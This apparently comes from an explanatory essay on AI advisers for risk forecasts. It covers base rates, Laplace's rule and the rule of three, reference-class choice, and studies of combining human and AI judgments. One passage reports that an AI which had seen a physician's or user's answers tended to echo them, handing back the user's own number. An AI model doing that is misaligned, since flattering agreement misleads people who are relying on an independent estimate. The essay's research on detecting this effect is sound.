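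The two advisers also differ in how often they mislead. With a base rate of 2%, the precaution is worth buying when the evidence multiplies the odds by more than 5.4. The adviser that halves the weight of the evidence recommends it only when that factor exceeds about 30, so its advice is wrong between 5.4 and about 30. The adviser that ignores the base rate recommends the precaution unless the evidence divides the odds by at least nine. It would do so in almost every case, and its users would probably learn to ignore it.

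The 10% threshold assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevented only half of the losses, the threshold would be 20%, and a 15.5% probability would no longer justify buying it. People can't see this if an adviser says only "act", but if they have the probability, they can compare it with their own costs.

### Risks that have never happened

In that example, the 2% came from a record that contained some events. People also want advice about risks that have never happened, and some methods fail for these. The formula that Ye and colleagues included in their agents' prompts, 1 − exp(−kt/n), gives exactly 0% if the event has happened zero times. No evidence can then raise the forecast, because multiplying odds of zero by anything still gives zero.

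Adding one to the number of events and two to the number of cases, as Murphy did for the weather stations, avoids this. This method, called *Laplace's rule of succession*, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year after n years without the event. This is the correct answer if you thought every probability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before seeing any data.

The *rule of three* instead estimates how high the risk could be without making a clean record surprising. If the annual risk is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 50 clean years are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 6%. The approximation is a little too high for short records, as the last column shows.

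| Years without an event | Laplace's rule | Rule of three | Exact limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.3% | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 15% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

If the precaution above has to be bought every year, 20 years without an event aren't enough to rule out a risk high enough to justify buying it. Even at a risk of 2% a year, 50 years would pass without an event more than a third of the time.

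Both rules assume that next year will be like the years in the record, which is doubtful if a factory has just doubled its output. Laplace's rule also depends heavily on its starting assumption when there is little data. With no record at all, it gives every event a 50% chance, even obviously very unlikely ones.

The choice of reference class can then determine the answer. Suppose a company runs a chemical plant of a new design, and an inspector's warning multiplies the odds of an accident next year by 4. Plants of the new design have had no accidents in 20 plant-years, the company's older plants have had 2 in 200, and the whole industry has had 30 in 1,000.

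| Reference class | Base rate | After the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New design, Laplace's rule | 4.5% | 16.0% |
| Company's older plants | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole industry | 3.0% | 11.0% |

With a 10% threshold, the forecasts from two of the three classes support taking the precaution. The only class without any accidents gives the highest forecast, because its record is so short that the result of Laplace's rule mostly reflects the starting assumption.

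You could instead start from the industry's 3% and update it with the new design's clean record. If you treat the 3% as one accident in 33 plant-years, adding 20 clean ones gives 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which rises to 7.1% after the warning. If you treat it as ten accidents in 333 plant-years, the 20 clean ones lower the rate only to 2.8%, and the forecast after the warning is 10.4%. The right weighting depends on how similar the new design is to the rest of the industry, which an engineer may be able to judge. If an adviser reports only "7%" or "10%", the engineer can't apply that judgment to the forecast.

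### How well the evidence supports each practice

The most direct support is for collecting the person's and the AI's judgments separately, then combining them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version on 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of whether people would be rearrested. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

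Having a second person break ties helps because people are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI contradicted someone and was right, the person accepted its advice only 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. That reluctance is useful when the AI is wrong, since people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time and tie-breakers only 47%. Overall, the tie-breaker method was about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases. If those gains and losses stayed the same, the method would lose its advantage with an AI that was right only about 53% of the time. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

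Berger and colleagues studied choices between two answers. For probabilities, the fixed rule could be to average the log-odds, which turns a person's 5% and an AI's 30% into 13%. One can also add a market price to the average instead of putting it in the AI's prompt. But averaging is too cautious if each source has separate evidence, as Bar-Hillel's two witnesses did.

A user's judgment can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the prompt. In an analysis they added later, the AI's list of diagnoses included all of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't. A user who writes "I think it's about 5%, do you agree?" may therefore get their own number back instead of an independent estimate. Asking for the forecast in a new conversation,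 without the user's figure, avoids this.

There is less evidence for reporting the base rate, the evidence and the final figure separately, but the argument for it is good. Separating them helps prevent double counting. If you and an AI have both read the same inspection report, you might treat the AI's forecast as new evidence and count the report twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who treat overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with an AI's help than without it. If the AI lists the inspection report as its evidence, you can see that you have already counted it.

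The risk is greater with several advisers. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people saw forecasts from two AI systems. In their final forecasts, they gave the AI forecasts weights of 0.37 and 0.28 and their own first forecast a weight of 0.35. If both systems had relied on the same source, that source would have had almost two-thirds of the weight.

However, people don't always use explanations well. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of whether explaining an AI's advice improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found worse performance. In three studies, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether a breakdown into base rate and evidence does better than these explanations.

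Stating the reference class, the count and the period takes only a few words. Users learn much more from "No accidents in 20 plant-years of this design" than from "0%" or "4.5%". They can also reject the class, or notice that they had already used the same record. The experiments on natural frequencies give some reason to expect that counts are easier to use than percentages, though the gains were modest. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that base rates supplied deliberately as reference points can help clinicians, unlike arbitrary anchors. The support for this practice in AI advisers is therefore indirect.

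The same is true of showing several reference classes. The choice of class can matter a lot, as in Murphy's questions, and can change a decision, as with the chemical plant. But when Schoenegger and colleagues told models to consider several classes in the 38-prompt study, accuracy barely improved. Showing the classes to a person might work better, because the person may know which class fits, but it might also let them pick the class that gives the answer they like. An adviser could reduce that risk by saying which class it prefers, and why, before showing the results.

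Anyone who builds such an adviser should test how both the model and its users respond to wrong base rates. They should also test the model with correct ones, since a model that ignores every figure it is given would pass a test that used only wrong figures. Jhang's results are a reason to test current models this way, because two of the strongest moved almost halfway toward a false figure attributed to a reliable source.

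Users need their own test, because training may not protect them from bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those whose advice had no errors.

A test on users also needs a group that doesn't see the AI's figure, to show how often people reach the same answer without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians in another group didn't see the AI's wrong suggestions but still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.
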